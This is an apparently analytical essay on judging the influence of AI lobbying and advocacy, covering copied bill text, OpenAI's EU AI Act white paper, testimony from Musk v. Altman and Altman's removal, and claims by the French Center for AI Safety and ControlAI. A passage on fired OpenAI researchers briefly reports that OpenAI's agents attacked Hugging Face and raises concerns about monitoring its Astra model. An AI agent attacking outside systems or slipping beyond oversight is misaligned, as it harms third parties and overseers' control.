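The researchers' results leave out Connecticut's bill, even though it has some of the best evidence of contact. Its sponsor, State Senator James Maroney, told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model bill and that he had considered their ideas. Key language in his bill matched the model nearly word for word. Maroney was still revising the bill at the time, so the later version that the researchers used may have contained less of Workday's text. They also trimmed all bills over 5,000 words to the passages around AI terms, which left 23% of the text on average and may have removed matching sentences. Or the bill may have had fewer than ten matching sentences even before trimming.

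The ten-sentence rule can miss a single copied sentence that matters more than the rest of a bill's wording. A line in the Workday model, which appeared with slight changes in at least six states' bills, applied the rules only to AI tools made or marketed to be "the controlling factor" in important decisions such as hiring. Critics said that employers could avoid the law by saying a person had made the decision, and that this would be hard to disprove without independent audits. A bill that copied only this line would have given employers the same loophole.

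The text also matched in Illinois and Rhode Island, but Workday said it had not lobbied on AI rules in either state. The wording could have spread without Workday's lobbying there, since legislators also copy from one another. Maroney ran a working group of legislators from several states who wanted their bills to be consistent, and Washington's sponsor had spoken to a California legislator whose bill Workday helped develop. A match in Rhode Island may therefore be good evidence that Workday's wording reached the state, but not that Workday brought it there.

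The ACLU had a stake in the comparison. It had endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence but lacks a part on data security. One of its lawyers had also criticised Workday's model in The Record. This stake hardly affects the counts, which came from a fixed rule, but it matters more for the explanation of why Workday's matches fell from five to one. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and advocacy against the model may have contributed, which would credit the ACLU's own side with part of the drop.

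The drop from five bills to one has at least one good rival explanation. In 2025, MLex reported that at least 20 states had proposed bills modelled on the Colorado AI Act. Sponsors who wanted a template no longer needed Workday's draft because they could start from a law another state had already passed. The 2025 count also covers only three and a half months, and a change this small could be partly chance.

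### Copying across states

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper covering more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025, found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a Georgia Tech study, reports similar patterns and distinguishes bills that sponsors reintroduce in a later session from near-duplicates in a single session. Both inflate a count of similar bills even when no outside group is involved, so an evaluator should group the versions of a bill before counting.

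Copying can be rare even though 20 states were following Colorado, because a bill can take another law's structure, such as duties for "high-risk" systems, and put it in new words, as in the sentence that scored 24%. States may also share a plan, not just a text. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes an Illinois AI safety law signed in July 2026 as the third in what appears to be a deliberately coordinated set. Illinois is the only state that requires AI companies to have independent audits of their safety practices. A high similarity score for the whole law would distract from that audit requirement, which is the clause that most needs explaining.

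Copying seems easier where the text is not binding. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, examined advice to schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico. They found that 78% of the documents cited TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, and some reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. The documents' priorities showed no relationship to a state's demographics, resources or politics. We'd expect this if education departments drew on the same few sources, but they may also have reached similar conclusions about similar problems.

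Some of the borrowing is open. Wisconsin's guidance labels material as "borrowed from" Washington's, so we know which state copied the other, which a similarity score can't show. Memon and colleagues distinguish these acknowledged adoptions from references that only list another state's document as a resource. An evaluator should make the same distinction when an advocacy group counts citations of its work.

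### OpenAI's white paper on the EU AI Act

In September 2022, OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper on the EU's draft AI Act to officials at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the Council, which represents the member governments. TIME magazine obtained the paper through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, judged that the lobbying appeared to have succeeded, because the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 met several of the company's requests.

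The draft law put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. OpenAI wanted fewer of its products to fall into that group:

| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default, if the provider excludes high-risk uses and works to prevent misuse | General-purpose systems were not high-risk by default, but a new category of "foundation models" had its own, lighter duties |
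| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if its text could pass for a human's | The amendment was gone |
| Leave low-stakes uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, out of the high-risk group | An exemption covered systems without a material effect on decisions |

The company also asked to be able to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time.

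A text-matching program can't find the second request in the law, because OpenAI wanted the amendment deleted, which left no text to match. Comparing successive drafts would show that the amendment had disappeared, but not who had asked for its removal.

Worse, a program that compared only OpenAI's white paper with a later draft would credit OpenAI with words that EU officials had written. OpenAI's suggested replacement wording for the section on employment included the phrase "screening or filtering applications", which it had taken from the official draft, and its proposed exemption for general-purpose systems repeated the Council's own language about excluding high-risk uses. Removing everything that was already in the official text before looking for matches avoids this error.

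Like OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. If their lobbying and OpenAI's would each have been enough on its own, the outcome was overdetermined.

The timing suggests that the white paper did not settle the matter by itself. In March 2023, six months after OpenAI sent its paper, the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, according to *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Members of the Parliament recorded 67 meetings about AI that month, including four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and seven with the American Chamber of Commerce. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that the proposal would cover many harmless activities.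 The retreat by June could have come from the lobbying, a compromise between the parties, or both.

It is also uncertain how OpenAI's argument reached the Parliament, if it did. TIME's documents show that the paper went to the Commission and the Council, but the dropped amendment was the Parliament's. Someone may have passed the paper on, or OpenAI may have made the same case directly to members, but an evaluator would need evidence that one of these happened.

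### What the 2024 law required

Perrigo described the June 2023 text as final, but it was the Parliament's position for negotiations that lasted until December. By the time the law came out in July 2024, the text had changed again. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the law dropped the category of foundation models and set rules for "general-purpose AI models" instead. Providers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. According to Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, they must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

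The companies lost some arguments. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the EU AI Act still requires a summary of the content used for training. OpenAI now publishes one, according to its *EU AI Act* guidance for customers.

Whether OpenAI won also depends on the starting point. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI, as Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The company ended up with many new duties compared with that proposal, but it did better than under the 2022 drafts that alarmed it, because it avoided the high-risk label. The comparison with the 2022 drafts is closer to what the white paper could have affected, but neither comparison shows what the Parliament would have done if OpenAI had sent nothing.

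Meta left better material for a text-reuse study. During the final negotiations, it sent member governments a 134-page table that put its own wording for dozens of provisions beside the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions. An evaluator could look for phrases in the law that appear only in Meta's column. Those phrases might still have come from someone else, because other companies and the US government were suggesting edits at the same time.

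### From copied words to causes

Distinctive shared wording is good evidence that a drafter copied from a source, but poor evidence that the source caused the policy. Suppose a bill contains an unusual sentence from a lobby group's paper. The chance of finding that sentence might be 90% if the drafter was working from the paper and 1% if the drafter had never seen it, so the match favours copying by 90 to 1.

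Shared wording is only weak evidence that the group persuaded the sponsor to want the rule. A sponsor persuaded by the group might use its wording 80% of the time. But a sponsor who already wanted the rule would still need a text from somewhere, and might use the group's 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 60, or about 1.3, so someone who began with a 30% estimate that the group had caused the rule should move to about 36%.

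Officials may have asked for the draft. OpenAI told TIME that it wrote its white paper at the request of EU policymakers. A company can still influence officials who ask for its advice, since they may be unusually ready to take it. But they may also have wanted technical support for a change they had already decided on. The request itself, or an internal note from before it, would help show which was the case.

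Advocates and companies can influence policy without their wording appearing in it. An official may accept an argument in conversation and have government lawyers write the clause from scratch. A company may persuade a legislator not to introduce a bill. The lack of matching text is therefore evidence against influence only when the group's method was to supply wording.

### Does adoption select for what was already acceptable?

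Groups that measure their success by how much of their language officials adopt face a more basic objection. *The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) uses citations in official documents as a main measure of the French Center for AI Safety's work, which includes amendments the center claims to have won. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already found acceptable. On this view, a rising count may mean that the group has learned to say what officials want to hear. Both sides prefer the measure that suits their own work, since ControlAI works partly by changing what is politically acceptable, which leaves no wording to trace.

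Counting adopted clauses overstates the influence of groups that propose what officials would have written anyway. For example, a cautious group might propose 20 clauses and officials might adopt eight, including six they would have written anyway. A bolder group might also propose 20, of which officials adopt two that nobody in government had considered. The cautious group has four times as many adopted clauses, but each group added only two that officials would not have written without it.

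The best reply is that a clause rarely gets into a text just because it is acceptable. Officials have limited time, and many measures that nobody would oppose are missing because no one proposed them. Charbel-Raphael cites mandatory incident reporting as a modest request that campaigners sometimes neglect while they pursue a moratorium. The two extra clauses in the example are real gains, even though they were acceptable from the start.

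An evaluator can estimate the bias by finding similar clauses that were equally acceptable but had no group behind them. If officials adopted 30% of those, they would probably have adopted about six of the cautious group's 20 clauses without its help, which leaves two that it can be credited with. It is hard to choose the comparison clauses fairly after the text is published, because every clause that got in then looks as if it had always been acceptable. It is better for the group to record, before officials decide, which of its clauses already appear in a government draft, which ones other groups are also requesting, and how likely it thinks each is to get in without its help.

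## Weighing interviews, memoirs, leaks and court records

Testimony is the main evidence of what decision makers noticed, what they feared and what they thought would happen if they refused. The term here covers anything people said or wrote about a decision, from a text message to a memoir. An evaluator needs testimony to find out whether Governor Hochul was afraid of a super PAC when she rewrote New York's AI bill, because matching text can't show that. A calendar can show that a minister met a campaign group, but not whether the minister was listening. Interviews can also uncover backroom dealings that nobody wrote down, as Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024) point out in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*.

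### How honest witnesses go wrong

*Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies* (Widner 2022) cites research that people cannot retrieve about 20% of critical details after a year and 60% after five years. Officials interviewed now about the 2023 executive order on AI would be relying on memories that are already three years old.

People also reinterpret what they do remember. Widner compares two interviews from late 2015 about the American military's response to Ebola in Liberia. One witness called the response irrelevant because the epidemic ended before the military's treatment centres were ready. The interviewer asked the other witness to think back to August and September 2014, and that witness recalled that models were then predicting more than a million infections and that the military had prepared for that. The second answer is more useful for explaining the decision, because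 the people who made it had only the forecast. Similarly, an executive who gave in for fear of a boycott that never came may later say sincerely that the threat didn't matter.

A harder problem is that people often don't know why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by finding a cause that sounds plausible.

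It seems best to trust people more on what they knew and feared than on what would have changed their minds. A chief executive who spent weeks on a decision probably understands it better than a shopper understands a choice of stockings. But an executive who heard the same argument from a safety researcher in May and from a newspaper in June, then acted in July, can recount both but may have no idea which one prompted the decision.

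### Ranking the evidence

A statement's value as evidence depends partly on when the speaker made it, for whom, and what they stood to lose by making it. Widner relays Bennett's suggestion to estimate each witness's motives and weigh the evidence accordingly. Someone who admits something embarrassing deserves more trust, and private or spontaneous remarks should be weighed differently from public or prepared ones.

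On those grounds, a reasonable default order for evidence about motives is:

| Evidence | When and for whom | What the speaker risks | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages and diaries | At the time, for a colleague or nobody | Little, if they expect secrecy | The writer may be bargaining, venting or thinking aloud |
| Papers released under freedom-of-information laws | At the time, for other officials | Embarrassment if the public reads them | Officials leave awkward reasons out |
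| Sworn testimony | Often years later, for a court | Prosecution for lying, and hostile questions | Lawyers prepare the witness, who may not remember |
| Anonymous quotations | Often within days, for a reporter | Their job, if anyone identifies them | Readers can't judge the speaker's motive or knowledge |
| Later interviews | Months or years later, for the public or a researcher | Their reputation and friendships | Hindsight, and a story improved by retelling |
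| Memoirs | Years later, for buyers and posterity | Usually little | The author tends to be at the centre |

The order is only a default. A former minister who admits in a memoir to being wrong about AI and changing course after a junior adviser's memo is more believable than one who texted the prime minister at the time to claim credit for the idea. Taking a personal risk to speak is also evidence that a source is sincere, but not that they know what happened. An employee who risks a job to say that protesters forced a decision probably believes it, but may be repeating what a colleague said.

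### Interviewing people about a decision

The following procedure deals with the commonest errors.

1. **Ask what the person saw.** An interviewer should find out whether the witness was in the room, and if not, who told them what happened there. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo argue that relevance matters more than numbers. They compare a study based on more than 600 interviews with one based on 35, and reject the assumption that the larger one must have stronger evidence.
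2. **Interview opponents and junior staff.** Widner's research programme at Princeton made a point of seeking out critics and people whose views had not prevailed. A lobbyist who lost may know exactly which argument won. Junior staff often have less to defend than the person who announced the policy.
3. **Ask about other causes first.** Widner warns that a question about an interest group's influence can lead people to put more weight on interest groups in their next answer. An evaluator of a protest should start with "What was happening when you decided?" and go through incidents, elections and competitors before mentioning the protest.
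4. **Compare accounts given separately.** Witnesses who have talked to each other, or read the same article, may repeat one story.
5. **Record refusals.** If every campaigner agrees to talk and every company official declines, the evaluator has heard one side, however many interviews that took.

Readers of interview studies often can't tell who refused to be interviewed. Tuncel (2026), in *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, examined 145 articles that used interviews with officials, politicians and other influential people. About 71% didn't say how the researchers had recruited interviewees, and 26% didn't give the number of interviews.

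Contradictions between witnesses are often useful. *Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods* (Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt, 2025) describes the evaluation of a programme that sent staff from local job agencies to learn at an advice centre for returning migrants. The manager who had set it up described a structured plan, but the staff who took part remembered little structure. Some months later, a new manager admitted that the curriculum was still in progress. The new manager knew less about the programme but had less reason to defend it. The evaluators then asked the donor for the work plan, which let them reconcile the accounts.

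Two people who seem to claim the same success can also both be right. One of Widner's witnesses said that at a meeting in late August 2014, the head of the American disease-control agency persuaded Liberia's president to support a new system for managing the Ebola response. Another said the agency's staff had begun setting it up with officials in July, and records show that on August 10 the president appointed someone to run it. Widner suggests asking whether something had shaken the president's confidence in between. If so, the staff might deserve credit for the system's adoption and the agency's head for its survival.

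### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's mission. The case left a public record that few company decisions in AI can match. The trial in spring 2026 produced 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

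The verdict in *Musk v. Altman* adds almost nothing to the evidence from the trial. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Michigan Public (2026) notes that this sidestepped the central questions of the case. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that the judge had said the trial came down to whom the jurors believed, but the jurors never had to say whom they believed.

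In 2017, OpenAI's founders refused to let Musk control a planned for-profit company. Altman testified at the trial that the co-founders felt no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities or better, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). If that was their reason, the decision is an example of insider influence, with colleagues blocking a powerful founder over a safety concern. But Altman gave this account nearly nine years later, while defending himself, and the reason reflects well on him.

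An email from September 20, 2017 is a better test of Altman's account. In it, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They wrote this privately during the negotiation, when they needed Musk's money. The email supports Altman's account, at least for the two people who signed it.

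It supports the account less well for Altman himself. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, in the same email, Brockman and Sutskever asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and said they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. The version published in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* also includes their admission that "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation." People seldom invent such an admission, so an evaluator should believe it and put less weight on what the two had told Musk earlier.

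The rival explanation is that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to run the for-profit themselves. Brockman's journal gives this some support, and he was writing privately, with no audience to impress. In November 2017 he wrote that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him, according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. But he wrote this about two months after the email, when he and Sutskever were discussing how to remove Musk from the board, so it is weaker evidence of why they had refused Musk's terms in September. They could also have objected to one person having control while wanting a share of it themselves.

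The email is stronger evidence than the testimony, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Brockman and Sutskever would put the objection in writing if they mainly feared one person's control, and a 30% chance if they mainly wanted the company for themselves, since the objection was also a good bargaining argument. The email then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Altman would almost certainly have given the same reason in court either way, say with probabilities of 95% and 90%, a ratio of about 1.06. If the initial estimate that fear of one person's control was the main reason is 50%, the email alone raises it to 67% and the testimony alone to 51%.

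Other statements on OpenAI's side add little, because the people making them already knew the company's defence. Brockman testified that nobody should have absolute control over the company, and OpenAI (2024) had given much the same reason in a timeline published during the lawsuit. Counting the timeline and the two men's testimony as three independent sources would be a mistake.

Exhibits also need checking against the full document, because lawyers choose the extracts. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* disputes a passage in which Musk appears to insist that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". It prints longer notes of the call, in which Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the longer version, Musk sounds much more willing to give up the non-profit form. OpenAI chose those notes too, so a careful evaluator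 would want the rest of the file.

### Why OpenAI's board removed Altman

Interviews with former board members are the second large source of testimony about OpenAI. Helen Toner voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. In May 2024, she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the four board members behind the decision had acted because they had concluded they couldn't believe what Altman told them. One rival explanation came from Reuters, which reported in November 2023 that researchers alarmed by a possible breakthrough had written to the board shortly before it acted.

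Toner spoke six months after the event, not under oath, about a decision many people had attacked her for. But Sutskever, who also voted for the removal, testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That fits a slow loss of trust much better than a sudden scare. Sutskever also had a financial reason not to criticise OpenAI's chief executive, since he estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports. However, he and Toner had discussed the decision before making it, and both had a reputation to protect.

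The 2017 email is more independent, because Sutskever signed it six years before he had a removal to justify. It shows that his doubts were real and long-standing. But because it is so old, it can't explain why the board acted in November 2023 rather than in 2019 or 2022. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. If that is right, he wanted the removal because he distrusted Altman, but its timing depended on who was on the board.

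The deposition also shows why the first step in the procedure matters. Sutskever had written the board a memo against Altman, and he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. A researcher who treated the memo and Murati's own account as two sources would count her twice. Reporters' books carry the same risk because their unnamed sources may have already told their story in court or to a newspaper.

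It is less clear whether safety was part of the board's reason for removing Altman. Toner said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review. According to the summary, trust had broken down, but the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. The two accounts are compatible if the board objected to being misled, whatever the subject. An AI safety group that wants to claim the removal as a success for inside work would need evidence that the board acted partly because the inaccurate information was about safety.

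### Who leaks and who sues

People who leak usually have a grievance, want to stop something, or hope to make a rival look bad, and that motive shapes what they release and when. This applies to the leaked Slack messages about OpenAI's president as much as to a minister's briefing against a colleague. A genuine message can still mislead if the leaker withholds the reply. The evaluator should ask what else the leaker could have released and who benefited from the timing.

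Lawsuits bring out documents that their owners would never have released, but only where somebody had the money and motive to sue. The 2017 emails between OpenAI's founders are public because Musk fell out with the others and sued. A company whose founders stayed on good terms may have had the same arguments and left no public trace. Court records also cover mainly what is relevant to the legal claims. Musk's suit was about control of OpenAI and its non-profit status, so the exhibits are a better guide to those disputes than to how the company wrote its safety framework. Someone who relied on them could easily conclude that personal rivalry drives most decisions in AI companies.

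Disclosure changes later records as well. Executives who have watched a lawyer read out Brockman's journal may decide not to keep one.

### The cost of speaking

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on October 1. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

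OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

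The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor its new Astra model, which the news site The Information had reported on September 1. Each described the dismissal separately too:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.
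- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter stated that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

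Korbak and Wang are first-hand witnesses to what OpenAI told them, but not to what its managers said to each other beforehand. Balesni's explanation is an inference. The managers know why they acted but have given only a general answer, which they would probably have given whether the reason was a serious breach, irritation with the researchers, or both. A company can also punish a real breach that it would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. The most useful evidence would be the date the investigation began, its written findings, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules.

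The effect of the dismissals on other staff may matter more to anyone judging OpenAI's later decisions than who was right. The three wrote that the way their dismissals were handled was making current employees afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to justify giving outside auditors less access. If they are right, future evaluators will have fewer witnesses and perhaps fewer candid messages to read.

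Insiders' silence is weaker evidence that outside pressure had no effect when speaking is dangerous. Suppose ten employees know that a warning from an outside evaluator changed a company's decision, and each has a 30% chance of eventually telling a researcher. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If fear of dismissal cuts each one's chance of speaking to 5%, the chance that all stay silent rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a researcher initially thought there was a 50% chance that the warning had changed the decision, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 3% in the first case but only to 37% in the second.

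So far, the evidence that staff have gone quiet comes mostly from the researchers themselves. The Axios report on employees' fears at Anthropic and OpenAI came out almost seven weeks after their letter. It drew on more than two dozen sources, so many people were still talking to reporters, though that figure covers both companies. Some staff may switch from speaking under their own names to speaking anonymously, which would keep the information coming but make it harder to check.

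Insiders' fear of speaking would also make the public evidence favour campaigns even more than it already does, because an engineer who persuaded a manager to delay a release may have to stay quiet about it to keep their job.

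## Discounting what people say about their own influence

People's accounts of their own influence are unreliable, but an evaluator can't ignore them, because the adviser and the official may be the only people who know what happened in a private meeting. It is better to work out what each speaker gains from a claim and discount the claim accordingly.

### Who gains from claiming credit and who gains from denying it

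| Who is speaking | Why they might overstate a group's influence | Why they might understate it |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign group itself | It needs donations and morale | Its support might embarrass a politician it helped |
| A private adviser | Funders want to see results | Boasting could cost them their access |
| A politician | Pressure is an excuse for an unpopular decision | They want to look independent |
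| A company | It can tell investors it had no choice | It wants a concession to look like its own idea |
| An opponent of the group | A powerful enemy is easier to discredit | Calling the group a fringe discourages its supporters |

Private advisers are in the most awkward position, because they may never see a minister again if they tell a newspaper that the minister used their memo, but may run out of money if they tell funders nothing. We expect them to be modest in public statements and confident in grant applications, so an evaluator should try to read both.

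Opponents can also exaggerate a group's influence, which is easy to overlook. Defenders of philanthropic funding for AI policy staff accuse its critics of exaggerating a network's power in order to discredit it, though the critics do have evidence. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer officials towards speculative dangers and towards licensing rules that suited companies with ties to the funder. That December, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank the foundation also funded, had played a key role in President Biden's executive order on AI.

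This is good evidence of access, and much of it was not widely known before. But the October headline, that the network "took over Washington", is a claim about control. To support it, the critics would need to show that an office took a position it would not have taken with different staff, since an office that already worries about AI is more likely to want an AI fellow. If the network's fundraisers told donors that their people had shaped the order, that would not confirm the critics' account, because both sides gain from making the network look powerful.

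### The dispute over the French Center for AI Safety

The co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety began a 2026 essay on invisible work by listing major outcomes and asking readers whether they knew who was behind each one. The co-founder wrote that the center had taken part in some of them and didn't really know who was responsible for many of the others, but told readers they could be sure that none had happened by luck. It is hard to see how anyone could rule out luck without knowing who was responsible.

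A commenter who works closely with the French system doubted that the center deserved the credit this implied. The commenter wrote that attribution was very hard to measure and that the center's actions seemed unlikely to have caused the outcomes.

The co-founder replied that the list consisted of open questions, but conceded that putting it just before a remark about having been in some of the rooms flattered the center. The essay has since been edited to say that the center was not in the vast majority of those rooms. It also includes a colleague's objection that insiders may have been able to push at all only because of outside pressure. The co-founder partly agrees, but answers that someone still had to use the opportunities that the pressure had created.

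The commenter accepted that the edit dealt with most of the problem. Readers should also discount the commenter's view, because it came with no evidence about any particular outcome and because people in the same small field may compete for the same officials' attention.

The co-founder also narrowed the center's concrete claims to four things that the public could check, or soon would be able to:

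- amendments to the Hiroshima AI Process
- a section on AI behaviours in a draft on red lines (limits that AI must not cross) at UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency
- a video with the French news creator Hugo Décrypte
- an opinion poll by the firm OpinionWay

These claims are much better than the original list, but they are of different kinds. Nobody doubts that the center commissioned the poll, but a poll is the center's own product and doesn't show that a policymaker did anything differently. The UNESCO text can't be checked until it is published, so the Hiroshima amendments are the best test.

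The center has made broader claims to other audiences. In *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, it told applicants that its contributions had gone into major documents such as the EU's Code of Practice, and that it advised decision makers "at the highest levels" in France, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Both claims may be true, but an applicant couldn't check either without knowing which contributions or decision makers the center meant.

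### Checking the Hiroshima claim

The G7 countries' Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Companies show how they follow it by answering a published list of questions, which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, administers. The co-founder wrote that the center had made sure questions were added on whistleblower protection, along with one on the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable unless a company reduces them.

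The first version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, launched in February 2025. It included a question on how companies defined types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks", but none on thresholds or whistleblowers. The second, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, came out in May 2026. Its Question 1A is about how an organisation defines thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may be considered unreasonable. So the threshold question is new, and its wording is very close to the co-founder's description.

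The whistleblower claim is inaccurate as stated, because no question in version 2.0 mentions whistleblowers. The closest is a question about staff training that gives "confidential channels to report concerns" as an example. Perhaps the center proposed a fuller question and someone cut it, or perhaps the co-founder was counting that phrase. The essay appeared after version 2.0, so its author could have based the claim on the finished text, but someone doing that would be unlikely to include whistleblowers. The mismatch therefore makes the claim look more like a memory of the drafting.

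The source of the threshold question is harder to establish. A footnote to it cites the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised in May 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Anyone who knew that document could have suggested the question in nearly the same words. According to other notes in version 2.0, one question and one answer option reflect commitments that companies made in New Delhi. OECD staff, or people advising them, were evidently going through such commitments and writing questions to match, and they might have written one based on the Seoul commitments without any help.

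On the other hand, the Seoul commitments were nine months old when the first version launched without a threshold question. Their existence alone can't explain why the question appeared in 2026, so somebody probably had to press for it, and that might have been the center.

Several other parties could make a similar claim. OECD (2026) credits a pilot involving organisations from seven countries and "input from individual experts", whom it does not name. OECD's *G7 reporting framework* page describes the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers" when it helped the G7 develop the framework. In January 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recommended tailoring questions to a company's role, and suggested asking who has authority over decisions and whether the board provides oversight. Version 2.0 includes all three ideas.

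It helps that Bogen and colleagues' recommendations are public and dated four months before the new version, but they may still have made no difference. Bogen and colleagues themselves report that companies had already told the OECD they didn't know whether to answer as developers or as users of AI.

The center therefore plausibly contributed to the threshold question, but it is much less certain that the question would be missing without the center. A draft from before the center commented, the comment itself and the next draft would resolve most of this uncertainty, and a short statement from an OECD official who handled the text might do the same. The size of the change also matters, since the framework is voluntary and a company without formal thresholds can describe its other policies instead.

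### ControlAI's claims about Parliament

ControlAI claims credit more openly. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the group "led to" two House of Lords debates on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The *2025 Impact report* on ControlAI's own website uses "sparked" instead. It also states that the group has "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly works, and it ends with an appeal to donors.

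The debates are easy to check because there is a transcript. Lord Fairfax opened the debate on January 8, 2026, and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. This is good evidence that ControlAI contributed. But he also described a lifelong interest in the subject, which he first raised in the Lords in his twenties and spoke on again two years before the debate. ControlAI began briefing lawmakers only in late 2024. The formal question, which the House of Lords Library published beforehand, cited a warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Lord Fairfax might well have asked for a debate without ControlAI, though his speech might have been different.

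The claim is stronger for the debate on January 29. Lord Hunt, who opened it, thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament, and asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence, which is close to what the group wants. He mentioned no earlier interest of this kind. Other prompts included a warning that week from Amodei and a remark at Davos by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about supporting a pause if others joined. But both came shortly before the debate and may only have supplied material for the speech.

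The debate did not change the policy. Hersey (2026) reports in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that the minister used the government's existing AI strategy to dismiss the call for a moratorium. Two of the speakers also doubted that a moratorium was possible or enforceable.

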